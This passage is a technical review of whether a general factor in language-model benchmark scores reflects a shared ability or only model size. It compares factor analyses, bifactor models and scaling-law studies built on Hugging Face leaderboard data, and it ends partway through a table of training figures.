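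Size's share of the covariance depends heavily on which models are in the sample. If a leaderboard had a much wider range of sizes, so that size explained 60% of the variance in each test, and the residual correlation were still 0.48, the overall correlation would be 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.40, or 0.79. Size would then account for 76% of the covariance. On a leaderboard where all models had the same size, it would account for none. The residual correlation would be the same in both cases, provided that the residuals are as strongly correlated among small models as among large ones. It is therefore the better figure for comparing studies with different samples.

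### How many factors are there?

An average correlation doesn't show whether the 19 subtasks share a single factor or fall into several groups. Kearns checked this with parallel analysis, John Horn's 1965 method for deciding how many factors a dataset supports.

The method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component captures, measured in units of a single test's variance. A component with an eigenvalue of 5 captures as much variance as five tests contain. The 19 tests give 19 eigenvalues, which add up to 19.

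If the tests had nothing in common, every eigenvalue would ideally be 1. In practice, even columns of random numbers correlate slightly by chance, so some of their eigenvalues are above 1 and others below. Parallel analysis takes this into account:

1. Generate many sets of random data with as many models and tests as the real data.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each set, sort them from largest to smallest, and average them by position.
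3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random one, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue is larger.

A large sample of models can support minor factors that a small one would miss. For 4,395 models and 19 tests, the eigenvalues from random data should run from only about 0.88 to 1.12, so a factor that captures little more than the variance of one test will pass. For 29 models and 27 tasks, as in the study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 3.5.

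Kearns found support for five factors in the original scores and six in the residuals. The sixth only just exceeded its counterpart from random data, and Kearns used five in the rest of the thesis, including the factor models that test whether the general factor is a stand-in for size. The leading eigenvalue fell from 11.70 in the original scores to 9.34 in the residuals, so the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

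The sixth factor is weak evidence that removing size uncovered another ability. Because the eigenvalues always add up to 19, the 2.36 the first one lost had to go to the other 18, an average of 0.13 each. That could easily lift an eigenvalue from just below the random level to just above it. The repeated base models also make the test too lenient, because the random data are generated as if every model were independent.

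The 20% fall in the leading eigenvalue, from 11.70 to 9.34, understates the role of size for the same reason that the fall in the correlation does. Kearns's figure of 9.34 applies after rescaling the residuals so that each subtask again has a variance of 1. If size explained 30% of the variance in every subtask, the first component would shrink from 11.70 to about 6.5 in the original units, a fall of 44%.

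The eigenvalues also don't quite fit the average correlations. The largest eigenvalue of a 19-test correlation matrix must be at least 1 plus 18 times the average correlation. That minimum is 12.5 for the original scores and 9.6 for the residuals, and both of Kearns's eigenvalues are lower. They were probably computed from Pearson correlations instead of Spearman correlations, in which case the Pearson correlations averaged at most 0.59 before the subtraction and 0.46 after it. This would not change the overall result much.

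### How far the result extends

All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. Some models may be better than others of their size at choosing from a list of options, which would raise their scores on every subtask. That skill would contribute to the residual correlation of 0.48, even though it doesn't show whether a model that is good at logic is also good at, say, writing software.

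The leaderboard data allowed a partial check of whether the multiple-choice format was the main reason for the correlation. According to Hugging Face, two of the other five benchmarks required models to write their answers. One used competition mathematics problems, and the other tested whether models follow explicit instructions, such as including a certain keyword. If the residuals on these two correlated with the BIG-Bench Hard residuals at close to 0.48, the format could not be the main reason. Kearns suggests extending the analysis to more diverse benchmarks and points out that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are contrived and don't test safety.

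The models are also old by now. The leaderboard stopped accepting submissions on 13 March 2025 because its creators thought its benchmarks no longer captured improvements in models' reasoning and ability to act on their own. Its BIG-Bench Hard scores were especially unsuited to models that reason at length before answering, since the scoring method did not let them do so. A much harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaces each task with a new one that targets the same kind of reasoning, according to OpenEvals' index of benchmarks. Repeating the analysis on this successor with newer models that are allowed to reason before answering would show whether the correlation of 0.48 was specific to the models and scoring of early 2025.

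## Is the general factor only a stand-in for size?

Kearns concludes that the general factor in benchmark scores is "illusory" and best explained as a proxy for scale. This is hard to reconcile with the average correlation of 0.48 that the same thesis reports after controlling for size. If the benchmarks shared only their dependence on size, controlling for it should have brought the average correlation close to zero.

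Kearns argues that a factor analysis of test scores alone can produce a factor that tracks model size, which a researcher may mistake for an ability. The claim is mainly about the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. If the claim is right, that factor should disappear when the analysis controls for model size.

### Four models of the same scores

To test this, Kearns fitted four statistical models, each with five factors, to the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. In the ordinary version, each score is a weighted sum of the five factors plus an error. The analysis was exploratory, meaning any subtask could depend on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, such as Ilić and Gignac's, the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor.

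The other version adds log size as a predictor of every factor f_j:

f_j = w_j log n + ε_j

Here w_j measures how strongly size affects factor j, and ε_j is the part of the factor that size doesn't predict. Kearns fitted both versions to the raw scores and again to scores transformed with the inverse of the S-shaped curve. The version with both the transformation and size is the structured capabilities model, the thesis's main proposal.

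The table shows how the large factors divided the common variance, and how much of the variance in each factor a logistic curve in log size explained:

| Scores | Size in the model? | Shares of common variance | R² with size, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

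In the ordinary analysis of raw scores, a dominant factor had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks, and the second factor had the largest on the other four. In the structured capabilities model, no factor accounted for as much as half of the common variance. Kearns takes this as proof that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

But the first and last rows of the table differ both in whether the scores were transformed and in whether size was added. The middle row shows that transforming the scores without adding size already reduced the largest share from 72% to 41%. Adding size then changed almost nothing, so the dominant factor disappeared because of the transformation. Kearns gives no shares for the fourth model, with raw scores and size. If its largest factor also had a share of about 72%, that would confirm that adding size alone does not remove the dominant factor.

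The reason the transformation had such a large effect is less clear. The transformation stretches differences among scores near chance and among scores near 100%, which changes which subtasks correlate most closely. This may have led the software to arrange the factors differently, because the same correlations allow many arrangements.

### How rotation can hide a general factor

In factor analysis, different sets of factors can reproduce the correlations between tests equally well. Once the software has found five factors, for example, it can replace them with five different mixtures of those factors without changing the fit. Choosing among these sets is called rotation, and it can turn one dominant factor into several of similar size.

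Suppose that two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.73, two arithmetic tests also correlate at 0.73, and every vocabulary test correlates with every arithmetic test at 0.55. Two factors can describe this in either of the following ways:

| | General factor plus a contrast | One factor per subject |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each vocabulary test | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.85 and 0 |
| Loadings of each arithmetic test | 0.80 and −0.30 | 0 and 0.85 |
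| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shares of common variance | 88% and 12% | 50% and 50% |

Both descriptions fit the data perfectly. In the second, the general factor appears only as the correlation of 0.75 between the two subject factors, so someone who saw just the shares of 50% and 50% would miss it.

Software usually looks for a rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. Kearns used a program called lavaan, and according to lavaan's *ESEM and EFA*, a page of its manual, the default method is an oblique geomin rotation. "Oblique" means that the factors may correlate. Geomin minimises the sum, over all tests, of

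((λ_1² + c)(λ_2² + c) … (λ_k² + c))^(1/k)

where λ_1 to λ_k are one test's loadings on the k factors and c is a small constant. The product is small if a test has a loading near zero on at least one factor. With c = 0.01, the sum in the example is 1.02 for the general factor plus a contrast and 0.34 for one factor per subject, so geomin would choose the second.

Some methods keep the general factor visible. *Genetic contributions to two special factors of neuroticism are associated with affluence* analysed 401,674 people's answers to a personality questionnaire, using a version of geomin that leaves the general factor out of the product. Each question can then depend on the general factor as well as on one narrower factor.

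Another method, described in *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, starts from the correlated factors. The analyst runs a second factor analysis on the correlations between these factors, then uses the result to divide each test's loading into a general part and a specific part. In the example with four tests, the general factor accounts for 75% of the common variance if both subject factors depend on it equally.

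This can change how real tests are interpreted. Canivez and Watkins (2010) applied the method to the WAIS-IV, an intelligence test for adults. The subtests grouped into the four factors the test's theory predicts, but the general factor accounted for a large portion of the common variance and the four narrower factors for small portions.

The shares of 41%, 36% and 14% therefore don't show whether a general factor is present. The correlations between the factors would help, but Kearns doesn't report them or name the rotation. The factors could correlate, because Kearns counts the covariances between them among the quantities each model estimates. The correlations appear directly below the shares in lavaan's standard output for an exploratory analysis.

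Rotation also affects how closely each factor seems to follow size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identified eight factors in language models' scores. Only one correlated noticeably with size (0.72), mainly because of a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The analysis used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. According to guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, varimax can make researchers less likely to find a general factor that exists. The eight-factor result is therefore only weak evidence against a broad factor that follows size.

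Kearns also cites a principal component analysis of the raw scores, in which the first component always captured at least 73% of the variance. But a first component is defined to capture as much variance as possible, and this one was unrotated, so it will look dominant next to rotated factors even if both describe the same correlations.

### What the fit statistics can show

Adding size to the model improved some measures of fit and worsened others. These are the figures for the two models of transformed scores:

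| Measure | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | Lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first four fit measures show how far the correlations that a model implies are from those in the data. By the usual standards, all four of Kearns's models fit acceptably, and the model with transformed scores and without size fit best. Adding size also made the fit slightly worse for the raw scores, raising the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) from 0.088 to 0.089.

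χ² increases from 1,547 to 2,127 when size is added because the model must then reproduce the relationship between size and each subtask, as well as the correlations among the 19 subtasks, with only five additional coefficients. The increase suggests that size has a stronger or weaker relationship with some subtasks than the five factors allow.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, measure how probable a model makes the observed scores, with a penalty for complexity:

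AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ

Here d is the number of estimated quantities, m is the sample size, and ℓ is the likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed scores more probable. Both criteria were lower with size included, for both raw and transformed scores. Kearns notes that the criteria cannot be meaningfully compared between raw and transformed scores, because the transformation changes the scale of the data.

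For the transformed scores, the five extra coefficients added 10 to the AIC, but the better likelihood lowered it by 3,305, for a net fall of 3,295. The fall is this large partly because the sample is large. In an ordinary regression with 4,395 observations, a predictor that explains 53% of the variance would produce the same improvement. The AIC therefore confirms that size is a good predictor of benchmark scores.

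The lower AIC when size is added doesn't show that the scores have nothing else in common. Adding years of schooling to a factor analysis of people's test results would also lower the AIC if schooling predicted the results, whether or not the tests measured a general ability. The factor model with size still has five factors, each with a part, ε_j, that size doesn't predict. Kearns writes that modelling a general ability harms the explanatory power of the model, but none of the four factor models had a factor specified as general, so comparing them couldn't test this.

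A good fit can't rule out a general factor either. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* points out that a model with several correlated factors may fit questionnaire data acceptably even when a broad factor underlies them.

### A factor that is about half size

The dominant factor in the raw scores was correlated with model size (r = 0.69, R² = 0.474). The highest R² between size and any of the 19 subtasks was only slightly greater, at 0.52. Still, size left more than half of the factor's variance unexplained.

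This R² is also a poor reason to call the general factor a proxy for size. Kearns interprets the factors in the structured capabilities model as valid estimates of capabilities, but the second has an R² of 0.554, higher than that of the general factor it was supposed to replace. Including size in the structured model lets size predict the factors, but doesn't remove the variation related to size from them.

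The R² of 0.474 fits well with the residual correlation of 0.48. Suppose one general factor produces the whole average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, so each subtask has a loading of 0.8 on it. If size explains 47.4% of the variance in the factor and affects the subtasks only through it, size explains 0.64 × 0.474, or 30.3%, of the variance in each subtask. By the partial correlation formula, controlling for size then lowers the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, the average that Kearns found.

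The close match is partly luck, because the formula is only approximate for these data. Still, it shows that the general factor can account for both of Kearns's results if size makes up roughly half of it, but not if size makes up all of it.

### The case for several abilities

Kearns's better argument concerns how the three large factors in the structured capabilities model relate to size. All three increase with size, but they start to rise at different points, and the later ones rise more steeply:

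- The first factor rises earliest. It has high loadings on counting objects, reading facts about penguins from a table, working out dates and recommending films.
- The second starts to rise at a larger size. It has high loadings on detecting sarcasm, choosing a funny misspelling and judging what caused an event, and moderate loadings on logical deduction.
- The third is high mostly in the largest models. It has high loadings on following a series of swaps and on working out when a person was free during a day.

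If this is right, the three abilities could be separate but still look like one because they all improve with size. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the positive manifold.

The explanation also makes a prediction that one could check. If size is the only link between the three factors, each pair should correlate at about the product of their correlations with size. Using the R² values in the last row of the first table, that gives:

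| Pair of factors | Correlation expected from size alone |
|---|---|
| First and second | 0.46 |
| First and third | 0.40 |
| Second and third | 0.48 |

Factor correlations close to these values would support Kearns. Correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 would mean that the abilities share much more than size. The structured capabilities model makes this check possible because it estimates the covariances between the parts of the factors that size doesn't predict.

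The residual correlations already make it unlikely that size is the only link. Suppose the 19 subtasks fall into groups of eight, seven and four, one for each large factor. Only 55 of the 171 pairs are within a group. If subtasks from different groups had nothing in common beyond size, those 55 pairs would need an average residual correlation of about 1.5 to bring the overall average to 0.48, and no correlation can exceed 1. This argument is rough because real subtasks are less neatly divided, and one that depends on two factors can connect two groups. Geometric shapes, for example, in which a model must name the shape that a piece of code draws, depends about equally on the first two factors.

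The order in which the factors rise could also be due to differences in difficulty. The third factor's subtasks are hard, so small models mostly guess on them and only large models' scores differ meaningfully. Factor analysis can therefore group hard tests together even if they require the same ability as easy ones. The transformation should reduce this problem, but only to the extent that the assumed curve fits.

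Kearns acknowledges that the factors come from an exploratory analysis and recommends a confirmatory one as the next step. A useful confirmatory analysis would include a general factor and several specific factors, use size to predict all of them, and measure how much of the general factor's variance size doesn't explain. Kearns also warns that the models in the thesis can't show whether size or the factors cause the scores.

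### Predicting a subtask from the others

Kearns also tested whether the structured capabilities model could predict scores on a subtask that it had not seen. For each of the 19 subtasks in turn, the procedure was:

1. Leave out the subtask and estimate every model's five factor scores from the other 18.
2. Take the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted subtask, and fit a linear regression that predicts those scores from the factor scores.
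3. Use the regression to predict the scores of the top 20%.

The test is demanding because the regression has to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. Kearns compared the factors with two alternatives: five principal components, as used in an approach called observational scaling laws, and size alone. The table gives the mean squared errors for the top 20%, on the transformed scale. The second column of errors leaves out Temporal sequences, the subtask about when a person was free:

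| Predictor | Average over 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The structured capabilities model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, where the errors were 5.879 and 10.087 respectively.

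The p-value of 0.637 matches a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. A paired test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, is more appropriate because some subtasks are harder to predict than others by any method. It gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

Even if the structured capabilities model had predicted clearly better than the principal components, this would not have shown that including size helped. The structured capabilities model used transformed scores throughout, whereas the principal components were computed from raw scores and then used to predict transformed ones. Comparing the structured capabilities model with the same factor model without size would have isolated the effect of size.

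Predicting from size alone worked much worse than both other methods and had the highest error on all 19 subtasks. A model's results on the other subtasks therefore contain information about the omitted one that its parameter count does not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the subtasks are correlated only because of parameter count, though some of that information could still be about other aspects of scale, such as how much text the model was trained on.

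## Estimating shared ability and the effect of size together

Residuals keep all of the measurement error in the scores, so a model that scores well by luck looks unusually good for its size. A single statistical model can instead estimate abilities, noise and the effect of size together. Kearns's structured capabilities model did this, but it had no factor specified as general. Hardy and colleagues fitted a model with such a factor to data from the same leaderboard and, contrary to Kearns, concluded that the general factor is strong and stable.

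### One general factor and six specific factors

Hardy and colleagues analysed how 4,281 models answered individual questions from all six benchmarks on the leaderboard. The benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions.

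Their preferred statistical model is a bifactor model. It has one general factor, g, that affects every question, and one specific factor per benchmark, s_k, that affects only that benchmark's questions. The probability that a model answers question j of benchmark k correctly is

σ(a_j g + c_j s_k − b_j)

where σ is the logistic function, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j and c_j are how strongly the answer depends on each factor. For example, if a_j is 1 and both c_j and b_j are 0.5, a model that is average on both factors has a 38% chance of answering correctly. Raising g by one unit increases that to 62%, while raising s_k by one unit increases it only to 50%.

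The basic version keeps all seven factors uncorrelated, so anything the benchmarks have in common must go into g. Luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, so it enters neither kind of factor, apart from some error in the estimates.

The benchmarks have about 20,700 questions in total, too many to fit the model to at once. Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted the model, and repeated this hundreds of times. In the regression on size, they gave more weight to more precise estimates.

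With these small sets, the median reliability of the general factor was 0.85, meaning that about 85% of the variation in its estimates was real and the rest was noise. The specific factors for BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR had reliabilities of only 0.25 to 0.29. In a model with one factor per benchmark and no general factor, the reliabilities for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro were 0.62 and 0.69. Most of what these two benchmarks measured consistently was therefore shared with the other benchmarks. IFEval and MATH measured more that was distinct, and their specific factors had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62 even with the general factor included.

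### How well the bifactor model fits

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures. They also refitted most of them after randomly shuffling which questions belonged to which benchmark, to see how much of the fit came from the real groupings and how much from having more factors to work with. A perfect fit would have a CFI of 1:

| Structure | CFI with real benchmarks | CFI with shuffled questions |
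|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.344 | 0.113 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | – |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.886 | 0.869 |

A model in which the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities fits very badly. A model with a single general factor fits much better, and adding the six specific factors raises the CFI by another 0.083. Grouping the questions at random still produces nearly half of that gain, 0.037, so benchmark names are only a rough guide to which questions belong together.

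The last structure fits best, but it was much worse at predicting answers not used in the fitting. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it gave the correct one a higher probability of success 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary bifactor model. A model with six unrelated factors also reached 95%, so the evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between questions, not from these predictions.

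Even the bifactor model had a CFI of only 0.843, below the usual minimum of 0.90 and the stricter 0.95 that Hardy and colleagues cite. Its standardised root mean square residual, another measure of fit, was 0.113, above the 0.08 maximum for a good fit. Its RMSEA of 0.049 was acceptable.

To find out where the model failed, Hardy and colleagues estimated the correlation that remained between each pair of questions after accounting for the factors. If the factors capture everything that two questions share, getting one right should be unrelated to getting the other right among AI models with the same factor values. Some pairs remained correlated under all six structures, and all six underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related.

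These leftover links make g harder to interpret. Hardy and colleagues show that an unmodelled trait, such as skill at answering in the expected format, would produce the same kind of links between benchmarks. The general factor may also have absorbed part of such a trait. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data for this reason, but the paper leaves open whether they do so for language models.

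### Which factors rise with size

The next step was to let each factor depend on the logarithm of model size, together with terms for how a model was tuned and who submitted it. Hardy and colleagues estimated this regression jointly with the bifactor model. The slopes show how much a factor rises with a tenfold increase in parameters:

| Factor | Slope | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
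| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

The general factor has by far the steepest slope. Among the specific factors, only MMLU-Pro's also rises substantially with size. This makes sense because MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and larger models can store more facts. The MuSR slope is close to zero, although it is slightly negative according to the paper's text and +0.04 in its table.

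The reliability of a slope is β² / (β² + τ²), where β is the slope and τ is its standard deviation across the random sets of questions. Reliability is low for almost any slope near zero, even one estimated precisely. Solving for τ gives about 0.2 for both the general factor and BIG-Bench Hard, so these two slopes were about equally stable despite reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.05. For MMLU-Pro, τ is about 0.45, nearly as large as the slope, so how strongly that factor rises with size depends a lot on which questions are sampled.

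Hardy and colleagues interpret the flat slopes for GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard as diminishing returns to size in complex reasoning. Larger models do score higher on BIG-Bench Hard, as Kearns's curves showed, but in the bifactor model that improvement comes through g. A flat specific slope means only that size adds nothing further. For GPQA, guessing is a simpler explanation. The average model answered 30% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected by chance, and the bifactor model has no term for guessing.

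### How much of the general factor is left

The share of the general factor that size explains depends on both the slope and how much the models differ in size, so size may not explain most of it even when the slope is steep. Hardy and colleagues' variance figures imply that the logarithm of size had a standard deviation of about 0.5, or roughly a factor of three in parameters. Multiplying this by the slope of 1.05 gives the size-related part of g a standard deviation of 0.53 and a variance of 0.28.

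The remaining variance depends on the units the regression uses for g. Regressions of this kind usually set that variance to 1, in which case size explains 0.28/1.28, or 22%, of the general factor's variance. Differences in tuning and between contributors would add to the total and lower size's share further. For size to explain 47%, as it did for the dominant factor in Kearns's raw scores, the remaining variance would have to be about 0.3. Even then, more than half of the general factor's variance would be unrelated to parameter count.

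The results for ordinary benchmark scores are similar. Size explained 13.5% of all the variance in scores, or 26% after Hardy and colleagues removed differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. The 26% is close to the 30% that reproduces Kearns's residual correlation.

Hardy and colleagues also link about 40% of the variation in scores to size, but actual differences in size account for about 18%. The 40% also includes differences in slope between groups of models and between benchmarks, multiplied by log size measured from 1 billion parameters. Because the typical model has around 6.6 billion parameters, a group with a steeper slope gets a higher average score even if all its models are the same size. This effect accounts for more than half of the 40%.

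A tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about 11 points on average, but the standard deviation of this effect was nearly as large. A single curve for all models therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained, and some of it could come from differences in how well developers train their models.

### Families that get more out of the same computation

The idea that model families differ in efficiency is central to observational scaling laws, the approach whose principal components Kearns used for comparison. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics,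 programming and other skills.

The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three captured about 97%. The scores had not been adjusted for scale, so the 80% includes any variance due to scale.

Ruan and colleagues then related each component, S, to the computation used in training, C:

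S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is how quickly family f improves with more computation, and ν_f is its starting level. They estimated C as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Within families, the line explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component. This is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the sample averages fewer than four models per family, and a steady rise across three or four points usually looks close to a line.

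Differences between families lead directly to positive residual correlations. Suppose that, at a given amount of computation, a family is d_f above the average on the first component. If benchmark i has weight γ_i on that component, the family's models will be about γ_i d_f above a curve fitted to all families. The residuals of benchmarks i and j then have a covariance of

γ_i γ_j Var(d_f)

which is positive whenever both weights are positive. The same argument applies if the curve uses parameter count instead of computation, as long as some families do better than others of the same size.

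Models in family A might perform as well as models in family B that used ten times the computation. If tenfold computation added 12 points on one benchmark and 8 on another, a curve fitted equally to both families would run halfway between them. Family A's residuals would be +6 and +4 and family B's −6 and −4, so the residuals on the two benchmarks would have a correlation of 1. If unrelated influences added as much variance to each benchmark as the gap between the families, the correlation would fall to 0.5.

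Whether this counts as ability or scale depends partly on how the terms are defined. Among models of the same size, family A is better at both tasks. Ruan and colleagues, however, treat their components as a substitute for scale that works across families, so an efficient family is treated like one that used more computation. The general factor could then be closely related to scale even if parameter count explains less than half of it.

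The components also predicted results on tests that were not used to compute them. Ruan and colleagues used results from only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. The benchmarks therefore share something that also helps predict performance on other tasks. Scale may explain much of this, since GPT-4 was also built at a far larger scale than the weaker models.

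A model family can be more efficient in some abilities than in others. For example, a developer can train mostly on code and get a model that is strong in programming and ordinary elsewhere. The formula allows for this by giving each component its own θ_f and ν_f. But principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so they cannot show whether families that are efficient in one ability tend to be efficient in others.

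### Correlations between family effects

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimated those correlations. In their statistical model, each ability of a language model is the sum of a family effect and the effects of its size, n, and its number of training tokens, t:

ability = α_f + β_1 log n + β_2 log t + β_3 (log n × log t)

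The family effect α_f is how good a family's models are for their size and amount of training data. An S-shaped curve converts abilities into a predicted benchmark score, and its lowest value is the score expected from guessing. Actual scores vary around the prediction, and they can vary more on some benchmarks than on others, so an erratic result on one benchmark need not be attributed to ability.

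Cai and colleagues used 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard. They chose four abilities because a standard criterion of fit improved sharply up to three and levelled off after four. They tied each ability to one benchmark that depends only on that ability: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning. The other eight benchmarks could depend on all four abilities. These constraints rule out the rotations that made Kearns's factors hard to interpret, so the correlations between the abilities have a definite meaning.

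The correlations between family effects are residual correlations at the level of families. They show whether a family that is unusually good at mathematics for its size and training data also tends to be unusually good at reasoning. Cai and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 for three of the six pairs:

- reasoning and mathematics
- reasoning and common sense
- common sense and following instructions.

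MATH requires models to write out an answer, so the first pair helps show whether Kearns's residual correlation of 0.48 came mainly from the multiple-choice format. A correlation above 0.5 between the two abilities suggests that the format was not the main cause, although correlations between estimated abilities should be somewhat higher than those between noisy scores.

The sample contained 285 models in 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family, because Cai and colleagues counted fine-tuned versions as separate families from their base models. When a family has only one model, its family effect is hard to tell apart from that model's peculiarities. The results are therefore closer to ordinary residual correlations between models than the word "family" suggests.

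The precision also varies between pairs. MATH, IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard come from the second version of the leaderboard, which has 146 families. HellaSwag, which tests common sense, comes from the first, and only 51 families appear in both. If the families were independent and their effects were known exactly, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from 0.37 to 0.61 with 146 families and from 0.26 to 0.68 with 51. Other benchmarks provide some indirect information about families that appear in only one version, but the effects are estimates and some families are variants of the same base model, both of which increase the uncertainty. The correlations are probably positive, but they could be well below 0.5 for the pairs that include common sense.

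Cai and colleagues also checked whether family effects carry over from small models to large ones. They withheld models such as the largest versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, estimated the family effects from smaller versions, and predicted the withheld models' scores. Nearly all the actual scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. These intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR, so the test was weak for those two.

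### Abilities respond differently to size and data

The slopes for size and training data also differed between abilities. In the table below, the unit is the standard deviation of the family effects, so a value of 1 means that the increase is worth as much as moving from an average family to one that is a standard deviation better. The figures convert the published slopes to tenfold increases, starting from a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

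| Ability | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.99 | +1.78 |
| Following instructions | +0.44 | +0.75 |
| Common sense | +1.93 | +0.88 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | +1.51 | +1.02 |

Mathematics benefits more from data than from model size, and the reverse is true for common sense. The difference for reasoning is smaller and less certain, since its slopes have larger standard errors. Instruction following depends least on either, probably because models learn it mostly in post-training.

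This affects how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. With about 6 × 10²² operations, the best choice for mathematics is a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, while for common sense it is one with 71 billion parameters trained on 0.15 trillion tokens. Both token counts are at the limits that Cai and colleagues set to stay within the range of their data, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact numbers.

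Because all four abilities improve with more data, controlling for parameter count alone leaves a shared effect of data in the residuals. For example, the training data of a set of 1-billion-parameter models might vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction (one standard deviation). If the family effects for mathematics and reasoning correlate at 0.5 and are unrelated to the amount of data, the two abilities will correlate at 0.61 among these models. If the family effects were unrelated to each other, the correlation would still be 0.25. Part of the residual correlation in Kearns's study could have come from this shared effect. The correlations that Cai and colleagues report exclude it to the extent that their formula describes it correctly.

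### One shared ability or several related ones?

All three analyses are consistent with a shared ability beyond parameter count, but their evidence differs in strength. Ruan and colleagues show how model families could differ on benchmarks in general, but do not measure how much of the first component remains after controlling for scale. Hardy and colleagues have by far the largest sample and treat noise in the most detail. By a rough calculation, at least half of their general factor is unrelated to size, though they did not control for training data and their statistical model fits imperfectly. Cai and colleagues control for both size and data and still find substantial correlations, but in a much smaller sample.

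The bifactor model represents everything the benchmarks share with one factor. Cai and colleagues allow four abilities (mathematics, common sense, reasoning and following instructions) to correlate freely, so their results give a better idea of how general the remaining ability is. If all six pairs of family effects correlated at 0.5, a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each ability would account for every correlation. It would explain half of the variance in each family effect, and the other half would be specific to that ability. A family one standard deviation better than expected at mathematics would then, on average, be half a standard deviation better than expected at each of the others.

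## Parameters, computation or release date: which measure of scale to remove

Kearns's residual correlation of 0.48 is the correlation that remains between benchmarks after controlling for parameter count. Scale also includes training data and computation, so if parameter count is a poor measure of scale, the residuals still contain part of scale's effect. Studies of newer models have used training computation or release date instead, but these measures also have problems.

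### What parameter count leaves out

Two models of the same size can differ enormously in how much text their developers used. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion in 2024. A scaling fit based on size predicts the same score for both, although the second took about ten times as much computation. Epoch AI has collected these figures for many models:

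| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training computation (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B (2022) | 176 | 0.38 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 70 | 2 | 29 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 70 | 15 | 214 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 33 | 18 | 554 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 15 | 22 | 34 |

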